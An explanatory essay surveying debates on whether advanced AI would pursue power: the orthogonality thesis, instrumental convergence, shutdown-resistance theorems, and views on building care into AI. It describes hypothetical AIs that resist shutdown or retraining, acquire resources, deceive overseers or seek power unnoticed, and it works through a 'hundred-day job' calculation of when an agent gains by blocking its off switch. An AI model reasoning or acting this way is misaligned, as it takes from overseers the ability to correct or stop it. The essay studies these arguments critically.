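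A forecast of danger needs at least three more premises. The first is that developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended, or intend bad ones. The second is that pursuing the resulting goals harms people, perhaps because agents with very different goals tend to want the same resources. The third is that the AI is powerful enough to succeed before anyone can correct it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) appropriately uses the thesis only to argue that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have an aversion to power. Without that guarantee, we have reason to check whether a system has these traits, but we can't conclude that it lacks them.

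### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Pinker, Zador and LeCun accept Bostrom's premise that goals are separate from intelligence. Their conclusion that a very intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone follows from this premise, and so does Bostrom's conclusion that such a machine need not be benevolent.

Pinker and LeCun trust engineers to give AI safe goals in place of the ones evolution gave animals. Bostrom agrees that the goals will come from the designers. In his earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would choose its original motives. But he thinks specifying the right goals is much harder than Pinker and LeCun believe, and that a powerful machine could do great harm with goals that were only slightly wrong.

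Both sides accept the orthogonality thesis, so it can't settle their disagreement. They need evidence about how well developers control their systems' goals, and about whether an AI could do serious harm without aiming to dominate.

### Two notions of intelligence

Some philosophers reject how Bostrom and others use the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI as a threat to human survival uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. (Vincent Müller is a philosopher, not the biologist Müller who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*.) The first premise of the case is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

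According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about control requires general intelligence, the kind humans have, because a machine that thought only about chess moves would threaten nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. But humans who think this way can also ask whether winning matters, and an adult playing against a small child may decide to lose. The premise about goals therefore seems true only of a narrower, instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal but never questions the goal itself.

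Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go-playing AI. People who fear such machines suppose that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but they don't seem to suppose that it could also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

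The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that it would be capable of both. He asks what standard the machine would use to judge its goal. Suppose an AI whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal while it considers this, so it will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be to keep its present goal.

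Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser would rewrite its goal, because that would result in more paperclips. So an AI may be able to think about its goals, and even change them, without its thinking leading it towards ethics.

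This answers the charge that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. A machine could think about anything and still judge it by the goal it already had. But this reply assumes that the machine has a definite final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. That is true by definition, so it doesn't tell us whether the AIs that people build will have fixed final goals. Häggström considers it debatable whether even humans have them. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore doesn't show that the argument is invalid, but it leaves open whether the argument applies to real machines.

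### Would a very intelligent mind do what is right?

Häggström's reply also assumes that the machine has no standard except its own goal. Moral truths, if there are any, might provide another. Häggström takes this possibility seriously, but points out that an objectively true morality would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover it, and knowing it would have to compel such an agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions.

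Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might turn everything, including human bodies, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise: using almost the whole universe for pleasure and keeping the Milky Way for us.

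Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he admits that his argument is somewhat circular. It assumes that stable goals such as paperclip maximising are possible, which the objection denies. The objection therefore remains open and is a reason to worry somewhat less. It is a poor reason to stop worrying, though, because it succeeds only if three separate and disputed philosophical claims are all true. Danaher has some sympathy for the objection but still thinks we should probably proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

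The philosopher Steve Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on moral truths. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) starts from the premise that programmers can write down only the simplest goals in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves it unclear whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a world with no paper left to clip. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn what its final goal was.

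Learning a final goal poses a problem, because learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means making one's beliefs, plans and goals fit together without treating any of them as fixed. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they really want from life.

A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its later selves. Petersen discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who is based on Parfit's man. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Someone in such conflict with her future self hardly counts as a single agent.

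Software can copy itself and split, so an AI would find no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen thinks it would also find no sharp line between itself and its human designers. It would see itself as continuing a project they began, and would ask why they wanted paperclips in the first place. Because their goals would be entangled with other people's, the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

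The argument's weakest step is from understanding other people's goals to sharing them. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to become a doctor and still coherently choose to become a painter. Petersen's account of learning also doesn't closely match how developers train today's language models. These models do learn their tendencies, but mostly through training software that adjusts their weights, rather than by reasoning about which goals would fit together best.

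Petersen accepts that his argument wouldn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to specify precisely, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly described paperclip. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. This estimate is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. But if he is even roughly right, forecasts of disaster should be less confident.

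### Objections from 2025 and 2026

Recent critics base their objections on how language models work. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the thesis does not apply to these models, and that separating intelligence from values would cripple any mind in the real world. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing which of countless possibilities deserve attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe and too many for any mind to examine. Heylighen argues that values solve this problem by determining what a mind ignores.

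Humans have many values, which often conflict and so limit one another. In Heylighen's account, a language model picks up a similar mixture from human writing and generates plausible next steps. If someone asks it to design a paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training would make that plausible. A machine that evaluated every step only by the number of paperclips would have more possibilities to consider than it ever could.

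But chess is also a counterexample. Chess programs beat the best humans without examining every sequence of moves. They judge which positions look promising, and those judgements all serve the single goal of winning. Heylighen could answer that the real world is far messier than a chessboard, but a charity worker and a contract killer live in the same messy world, have much the same sense of what is relevant in it, and use that sense for very different ends. The frame problem makes a mind that calculates everything from one number look unrealistic, but it does not show that capable minds must have good goals.

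*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which drew on 783 works of science fiction, found that a language model showed an understanding of ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario. It concludes that the data appear to challenge the orthogonality thesis. But one capable system with a good grasp of ethics shows only that the two can occur together, which the thesis already allows. Understanding what people want is also different from wanting it for them, since a confidence trickster can understand his victims very well and still cheat them.

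*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a stronger objection because it challenges the forecast. It discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. In a well-known example, a simple game-playing agent that was supposed to use keys to open chests learned to collect keys instead. The paper points out that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, and that no known example comes close to a failure that would lead to catastrophe. It also predicts that such errors will become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

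An AI may be able to explain a mistake without wanting to avoid it, and the paper accepts that bad goals may be hard to detect. But its main point still holds. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will have disastrous goals has to explain how it would get them, not just say that such goals are possible.

A recent forum essay, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, accepts that the thesis is logically possible but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about AI descended from language models. One of its arguments is that a mind able to foresee all the consequences of its actions would cooperate, because betrayal would destroy things it depends on. But this gives an AI a reason to cooperate only while it depends on those things. As Armstrong notes, an AI that cooperated as a means to an end would stop once cooperation no longer served that end.

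The essay also claims that removing the safety training from language models reliably makes them less capable. If so, this might show that some pairings of intelligence and goals are harder to build than others, though retraining can damage a model for reasons unrelated to its values. The author says he would change his mind if, for example, a system trained on human text developed truly alien goals and kept them as it became more capable.

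## The view that an AI could harm people without hating them

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. An AI whose only goal sounds harmless, such as winning at chess or counting grains of sand, would still need computers and electricity, and it couldn't pursue that goal after someone switched it off. If people control what it needs, it could come into conflict with them without feeling anything about them.

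### The chess robot

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals will still do harm unless their designers take great care. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that even a robot built to play chess could be dangerous.

A robot that judges every outcome by the number of chess games it wins will try to stop people from unplugging it if it misbehaves, because an unplugged robot wins no more games. It also has a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would help it win. If its designers put up a barrier, it will look for a way around it. Omohundro compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

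The robot would also guard its goal. Omohundro imagined a book-loving AI that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. Judged by what the AI wants now, that would be a disaster, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its goals. He allowed for a few exceptions, including an AI that deliberately acquires a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the AI itself, and then reveals the desire to deter attacks. The AI would afterwards want revenge for its own sake, which is close to malice. Omohundro treats the case as an oddity, but it means that an AI with no ill will could in principle develop ill will through its own reasoning.

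The argument assumes an AI that ranks outcomes consistently and picks the action with the best expected result. Omohundro thought that AIs would become like this even if they did not start that way, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. An AI able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that rarely meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them.

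Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a different objection, that a chess program would never consider stopping someone from pulling out the plug, however much computing power it had, because its goal means nothing outside the board positions it searches. That is true of chess programs, but Omohundro supposes a robot that can think about anything in the world that affects its results. AI agents that run programs and browse the web are somewhere between the two. They can affect some of the files and machines they run on, so they could at least consider a plan to keep themselves running.

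### Survival, goals and resources

Building on Omohundro's observations, Bostrom argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, unchanged goals, resources, better thinking and better technology. The first three matter most for conflict with people.

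An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, because it can do more for that goal if it is still around later. However, Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. Software can copy itself, so an AI need not mind being deleted if a copy with the same goal carries on. It might therefore accept being switched off for good but still resist retraining.

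An AI can also have reasons to change its goals. An AI that wanted to make deals might find that nobody trusted it. If others could inspect its goals, it could become more trustworthy by making promise-keeping a final goal. The same kind of reasoning led to revenge in Omohundro's example.

Resources are the most worrying of the three, because an agent that wants only to survive might leave everyone else alone. Even an AI with a modest goal might not stop acquiring resources once it had enough. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the AI and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and keep gathering equipment to check with.

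This argument depends on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom's examples involve a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with technology such as self-copying spacecraft. He says an agent without such technology may often find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort. He also admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of rivals would complicate matters. His most dramatic prediction, an AI that expands through space until the universe's own expansion stops it, therefore applies to a very unusual situation.

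### Hatred, love and atoms

Yudkowsky (2008) gives the best-known statement of this view in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

In Yudkowsky's chapter, the line follows a story about a superintelligence that thinks far faster than people do, though people often quote it alone, as if it described any AI. The AI in the story works out how proteins fold, has the materials it needs delivered by courier, and within about a week has the beginnings of molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. It would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that this would happen. He thought it was cautious for an engineer to assume an AI would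 have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people if it had magic powers is a bad design even if it never gets them.

As with Hawking's engineer and the ants, the AI's indifference is deadly only because the AI also has a use for people's atoms and can take them. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Yudkowsky calls leaving people alive an "opportunity cost" because the AI could have made something else from the same material.

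### A hundred-day job

To illustrate the reasoning, suppose an AI agent gains 1 unit of value for each day it works on a 100-day job. There is a 30 per cent chance that people will switch it off after day 10. The agent can let them decide, or it can give up 5 units to block the switch.

If it complies, it gets 10 units for the first ten days and has a 70 per cent chance of the remaining 90:

10 + 0.7 × 90 = 73 units

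If it blocks the switch, it works all 100 days and loses 5 units, which leaves 95, or 22 more than if it doesn't block it. The agent isn't acting out of malice, since it gains nothing from anyone's suffering. It has no wish to survive either, because it values being switched on only for the work it can do.

Small changes reverse the result:

| Situation | Comply | Block |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 73 | 95 |
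| The attempt to block fails 30% of the time and then earns nothing | 73 | 66.5 |
| The agent counts overriding people as a loss of 30 units | 73 | 65 |
| The job lasts 20 days | 17 | 15 |
| The chance of being switched off is 3% | 97.3 | 95 |

The agent should comply if the chance of failure is above about 23 per cent, because it needs at least a 73/95 chance of success. It should also comply if it gives people's wishes a weight of more than 22 units. If everything else stays the same, blocking isn't worthwhile on a job shorter than about 27 days, or when the chance of being switched off is below about 6 per cent.

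A fixed weight on people's wishes may not be enough when more is at stake. If the job lasts 1,000 days, complying yields 703 units and blocking the switch yields 995. An agent that counted overriding people as a loss of 30 units would have complied on the shorter job, but not on this one. To make it comply on every job, its designers would have to make the weight grow with the stakes or make people's decision a limit that the agent won't override for any gain.

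These numbers show that an agent can have a reason to block a switch without any hostility, and that the reason can easily disappear. Because the numbers are invented, they can't show how likely a real AI is to block one.

### The coffee robot

Russell's coffee robot is the simplest case of an AI that would harm people without hating them. It does best at its task by disabling anyone who might switch it off. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell called this conclusion "a simple mathematical observation". Nobody in the debate found a mistake in the mathematics, but the participants disagreed about whether anyone would build such a robot and whether people could stop it.

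LeCun gave five answers. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to survive, so you can switch it off. He said someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Designers could add new terms to the objective when they discovered bad behaviour, much as parents and laws shape people. Even a superintelligent machine could be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. Finally, a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

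The first answer is right about fetching coffee, but it doesn't help with a job that lasts for years. The last two are about winning a fight after things have gone wrong. Russell found the idea of defensive machines "frankly terrifying", and Bengio took him to mean that the machines would have weapons and might have badly chosen objectives of their own. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems.

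Zador questioned whether violence would be the best plan, since a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Suppose the agent in the hundred-day job could spend 1 unit showing people its work, and this cut its chance of being switched off to 4 per cent. Its expected total would then be 95.4 units, slightly more than if it blocked the switch. Zador's point is a good one, since conflict is often wasteful. But Russell answered that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. The calculation is also the same whether the agent shows people its work honestly or deceives them about it.

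LeCun compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true, but nobody would have a reason to leave out the brakes. Their best example of a real system was Facebook. LeCun, who worked there, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had given a hugely influential system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed engineers noticing a bad side effect and correcting it, as they ordinarily do.

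The example supports both of them, because Facebook's software did nothing to stop its engineers from changing it. LeCun expected AI to be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. The argument about goals challenges this directly, because if a capable agent has a reason to keep its present goal, it also has a reason to interfere when its designers try to add a safeguard. LeCun's remedy of correcting mistakes as they appear therefore works only if the AI can't resist correction or wouldn't try to.

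Russell proposed no longer giving machines fixed objectives. A machine uncertain about what people wanted would leave alone the parts of the world whose value was unclear. Bengio liked this approach. He also suggested that the two sides might differ partly over how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not be, because human survival was at stake.

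One of LeCun's replies is out of date. He said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, and that until someone had the beginnings of a design for one, the people in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". AI agents are now on sale, so it is no longer premature to ask what they have reason to do.

### Hinton and Mitchell on survival

Seven years later, in Quanta Magazine, Mitchell disputed Hinton's claim that an agent able to set itself subgoals will see that it has to survive. She replied that people asked to get a cup of coffee don't start gathering all the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument takes for granted a picture of intelligence that "isn't really correct".

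Mitchell is right that intelligent beings often pursue a goal without going to extremes. Yet a person going out for coffee still looks both ways before crossing the road. Even if they cared only about the coffee and had none of their many other reasons to stay alive, they would have a reason not to step in front of a bus. They don't rob the café or tie up anyone who might delay them, because the errand takes ten minutes, they care about other people, and they would probably get caught. So Hinton could be right that an agent will see that surviving is useful, but that doesn't mean it will do anything drastic to survive.

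Mitchell also notes that nobody imagines Sora, a program that generates videos, scheming to avoid being shut off before it finishes a video. She thinks people suspect chatbots of this only because chatbots use language. But Hinton's claim was about agents that create subgoals, so a program that simply turns a request into a video is a poor test of it.

Mitchell takes her example of something that does pursue one goal at all costs from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who named the large corporation. She thinks people who fear AI are really imagining a company that would wreck the world for its shareholders. Russell had used companies to make the opposite point in 2019. When LeCun claimed that threats to human existence have to be designed as such, Russell answered that nobody had set up fossil fuel companies in order to change the climate. Corporations are a reasonable example of harm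 without hatred, though people with evolved motives still run them.

Hinton's evidence is also weaker than his argument. In a lecture, he described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. But according to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered.

### What the theorems prove

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* says that confusion "hangs thick in the air" throughout the 2019 exchange and could disorient a newcomer. Russell had shown that in one imaginary situation, an AI with a particular goal does best by disabling a human. Zador replied that such solutions are rare. To settle whether they are rare, someone would have to consider many possible goals and count how often seeking power is the best way to achieve them.

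The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). A small example shows the idea behind their proof. A robot at a junction can turn left and shut down for good, or turn right and go on to any of three rooms and stay there. The robot's goal gives each of these four outcomes a different score.

There are 24 ways to distribute four scores among four outcomes, and each represents a different goal. Shutdown gets the highest score in 6 of them, so the robot should turn left for those 6 goals and right for the other 18. None of the goals has to include a wish to stay switched on. Turning right is usually better because it leads to more outcomes, one of which is likely to have the highest score. With 99 rooms instead of three, turning right would be best for 99 per cent of the goals.

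Turner and his colleagues extended this kind of counting to a wide class of Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They defined power as, roughly, the ability to achieve many different goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises their finding that, when the reward function is random, the best policies statistically tend to move towards states with more power.

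This result shows that an AI could avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, but people sometimes claim it shows more than it does. In the theorem, "power" includes merely keeping one's options open, so turning right at the junction counts as seeking power even though it harms nobody. The proof also gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the scores, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling. A developer who rewards the robot for shutting down on request is deliberately aiming for one of the 6 goals in the minority. Finally, the theorem is about the best possible behaviour for a given goal, while training produces behaviour that was only good enough to earn rewards.

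Later papers tried to close the last two gaps. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that an agent doesn't have to be perfect to have a similar tendency, so long as changing some setting can redirect it towards many different outcomes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only the goals that would fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, with some simplifying assumptions, that an agent with one of those goals would probably avoid shutdown when it faced the choice in a new situation. The result still depends on the assumption that a trained system has learned a goal and acts on it consistently.

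In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow did a similar exercise using decision theory, with more mixed results. He supposed that an agent's desires were selected at random and asked which choices it would tend to favour. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later, but he found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this only weakly supports a forecast of catastrophe.

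Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, raises a further problem in his paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but says that we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a large fortune and a large audience are both forms of power, but the fortune would be more useful for building a telescope, while the audience might be more useful for starting a religion. So if we know only that an agent will seek power, we may not be able to predict much about what it will do.

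Tarsney thinks the prediction that AI agents will seek power is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could get both a fortune and an audience, so it matters less which one it wants. The theory is therefore a poor guide to weak systems and a better guide to the very powerful ones that people worry about most.

### From useful to catastrophic

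An agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses this distinction to divide Bostrom's thesis into two claims, and he adds a third. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue it. The third is that many will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. A forecast of catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Thorstad thinks most of the evidence is for the first.

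Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Very few people want to rule the world, and most of the others have reasons besides expecting to fail. In terms of the hundred-day job, they put a heavy weight on what others want. Turner's theorem doesn't close the gap between having a use for power and trying to seize it, and Thorstad also argues that such theorems fail to establish the catastrophic claim.

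Slightly wrong values would not be enough to cause a disaster. An AI that cared a little too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned in a strict sense, since nobody wanted it to have that preference, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow governments. Thorstad describes two more serious failures. In one, the AI gives far too little weight to some ways in which people could lose power. In the other, it gives that loss a reasonable weight but values its own goal so highly that enough progress towards the goal outweighs it. The second failure occurred when the job grew from 100 days to 1,000.

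Thorstad argues that neither failure is inevitable, using Russell's story of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, then asked whether it would infect people to speed up the research. It refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm. This is good evidence that a modern AI need not interpret an instruction as literally as the machine in Russell's story. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because GPT-4o only had to say what it would do and had no research to speed up.

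Developers can try to train an AI to give people's wishes more weight, for example by penalizing it whenever it seeks power. But they can penalize only the power-seeking they notice, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often leads to useful results, which earn rewards. Penalties might therefore teach the AI to seek power without being noticed. Training could also work as intended, and instrumental convergence doesn't show which will happen.

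The argument for serious harm therefore requires three things of an AI. Its goals must reach far enough into the future to make survival and resources worth fighting for, it must care little about people compared with those goals, and it must have a real chance of success, since it could lose everything if it failed. Today's AIs often don't meet the first condition because their tasks are short, though AIs that take on longer tasks or work for months would come closer. Whether an AI meets the second depends on what its training has made it care about.

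The third condition can change while the AI stays the same, and an AI that cooperates only as a means to its goal may then turn against people, as Bostrom warns. Suppose two agents are doing the hundred-day job. One gives people's wishes no weight, and the other counts overriding them as a loss of 30 units. If an attempt to block the switch has a 30 per cent chance of failing, both agents comply, and an observer could not tell them apart. If the chance of failure drops to 10 per cent, the first agent expects 85.5 units from blocking and 73 from complying, so it blocks the switch, while the second still complies.

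## The view that care for others must be built in

One agent in the hundred-day job let people switch it off because it gave weight to their wishes, but its regard for their wishes was an assumption of the example. People and many other animals also give weight to what happens to others, and biologists can explain much of how they came to do so. An AI doesn't share that history, so some researchers expect it to care about people only if somebody makes it care. They disagree about how to do this.

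### What kinship explains

Natural selection spreads genes that leave more copies of themselves, so it seems puzzling that any animal gives up food or safety for another. The biologist W. D. Hamilton solved much of the puzzle in 1964. Close relatives share many genes, so a gene that leads animals to help their relatives can spread even when the helper loses by it. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

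r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. The r stands for relatedness, which is how much likelier two individuals are to share a gene by recent descent than random members of the population. Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the recipient 3:

| Recipient | Relatedness | Relatedness × benefit | Greater than the cost of 1? |
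|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |
| Unrelated being | 0 | 0 | No |

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when the relative's gain, multiplied by their relatedness to the helper, is greater than what the helper loses. A full sibling, with a relatedness of 1/2, must gain more than twice what the helper loses, and a first cousin, with a relatedness of 1/8, must gain more than eight times as much. No gain is large enough for an unrelated being, whose relatedness is zero. An AI shares no genes or ancestors with anyone, so kinship gives no reason to expect it to care about people.

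Kinship theory gives no reason to expect hostility either. In Hamilton's rule, harm is a negative benefit. If an animal gives up one unit of fitness to make an unrelated animal lose three, relatedness times benefit is 0 × −3, or zero, which is less than the unit it gave up. Selection can favour harm that lowers the attacker's own fitness only when relatedness is negative, meaning that the victim is less likely than a random member of the population to carry the gene. Biologists call this spite, and it is the closest thing in the theory to malice. Selection can favour harm that benefits the attacker even when relatedness is zero. An animal that drives an unrelated rival away from a carcass gets the meat, and under the rule the rival's loss doesn't reduce that gain. Zero relatedness therefore predicts indifference, which leads to conflict only when there is something to gain.

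Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures how much more genetically similar two individuals are than the average pair in their population, so the DNA that all living things share doesn't count towards it. Two human strangers share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA, yet their relatedness is roughly zero. A gene becomes more common only if its carriers do better than everyone else, and helping a random stranger helps rival versions of the gene as much as your own. Humans also share nearly 99 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees, but that figure doesn't enter Hamilton's rule either, because helping a chimpanzee doesn't make any gene more common among humans.

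### Care without kinship

Animals don't calculate relatedness. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, because it tends to put food into gaping mouths in its nest. Selection produced this tendency because those mouths usually belong to the warbler's own young, but the tendency doesn't depend on the chick being kin.

Human affection spreads in a similar way. People adopt unrelated children and love them, and they grieve for dogs. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun regards this as a side effect of parental instinct, which leads humans and many other species to protect helpless or cute creatures, even ones they might otherwise eat. Affection also depends on experience. A study described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college found that when people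 feel rewarded by someone's happiness, their brains start responding to that person as they would to a favourite.

Animals also help non-relatives that may return the favour, as the biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1971. In the example above, helping benefits the helper on average if the chance of getting an equal favour back is above one third. Vampire bats can starve after a few nights without a meal. They bring up blood for hungry companions, including unrelated ones, and are more likely to feed those that have fed them before. Trading favours works only if the animals meet again and each has something to offer. A sufficiently powerful AI might not need anything people could offer.

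An adoptive parent needs a brain that finds a baby's crying hard to bear and its smile rewarding, but doesn't need to share the child's genes. Adoptive parents inherited that kind of brain from ancestors who mostly raised their own children. The obstacle to an AI caring about people is therefore that it hasn't inherited anything that makes their happiness rewarding, not its lack of human relatives in itself. Engineers might be able to supply a substitute.

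### Ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how human motives might guide the design of safe AI, thinks designers would have to build care for others into an AI. In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would lie, cheat and steal whenever it was useful, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. By "sociopath" he means an AI that is indifferent to people and comes into conflict with them over other goals, not one that hurts them for pleasure.

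Byrnes focuses mainly on "brain-like" AI, which would learn roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. It would build a model of the world, use it to plan, and learn from rewards which situations to seek. He considers today's language models profoundly different.

His argument starts from what a superintelligence could do. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years, or invented a new science, could not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the ones that work. Byrnes thinks only two explanations are available in practice. The AI might imitate skilled people. Or it might have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism. (Philosophers use the same word for a theory of ethics, but he means a way of choosing actions.)

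A search of this kind uses any means that work. If the objective is to make a person happy, the surest way may be to drug them by force. If the AI learns that lying is bad, the search may turn this into a rule against getting caught lying. Byrnes says that programmers who worked with such systems before language models became dominant will confirm that the systems are ruthless unless somebody makes a special effort to prevent it.

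Imitation doesn't have this problem, because most of the people the AI imitates are not ruthless. Byrnes believes language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. Humans developed language, science and industry with nobody to copy, by planning and learning from results. A superintelligence would have to do the same, so he expects engineers either to add consequentialism to language models or to replace them with something that has it.

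By this account, people are consequentialists too, but evolution also gave them social instincts, which keep most of them from being ruthless. Engineers would have to give an AI something similar, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how.

### Objections to Byrnes

Readers questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only possibilities. One pointed out that people learn a great deal just by being surprised, without copying anyone or pursuing a particular outcome. Another replied that researchers have worked on the problem for decades and found only two methods that work. This doesn't rule out a third method that researchers haven't found yet.

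It doesn't rule out a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning either. An AI that started by imitating people might become good at pursuing goals and still have fairly human goals. This is a strong objection because companies already do something close to this, starting with imitation and then using reinforcement learning. One reader noted that the growing use of reinforcement learning should also make Byrnes less certain that language models owe their abilities to imitation.

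Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world, and then someone checks whether they have invented new sciences. To succeed, the models would have to keep changing their own weights. If they kept whatever ideas seemed right, errors would accumulate, so they would have to test ideas against some objective. Byrnes argues that over the centuries this learning would dilute whatever kindness came from human writing, until the models ruthlessly pursued the objective.

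Another reader suggested that developers could keep training the AI's character while it learned. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and this often strengthens those values. A scientist may change her mind about most of her subject over forty years and still love her children. The reader thought methods like continued character training were more than 50 per cent likely to produce "nice AIs", though he was more nervous about superintelligence.

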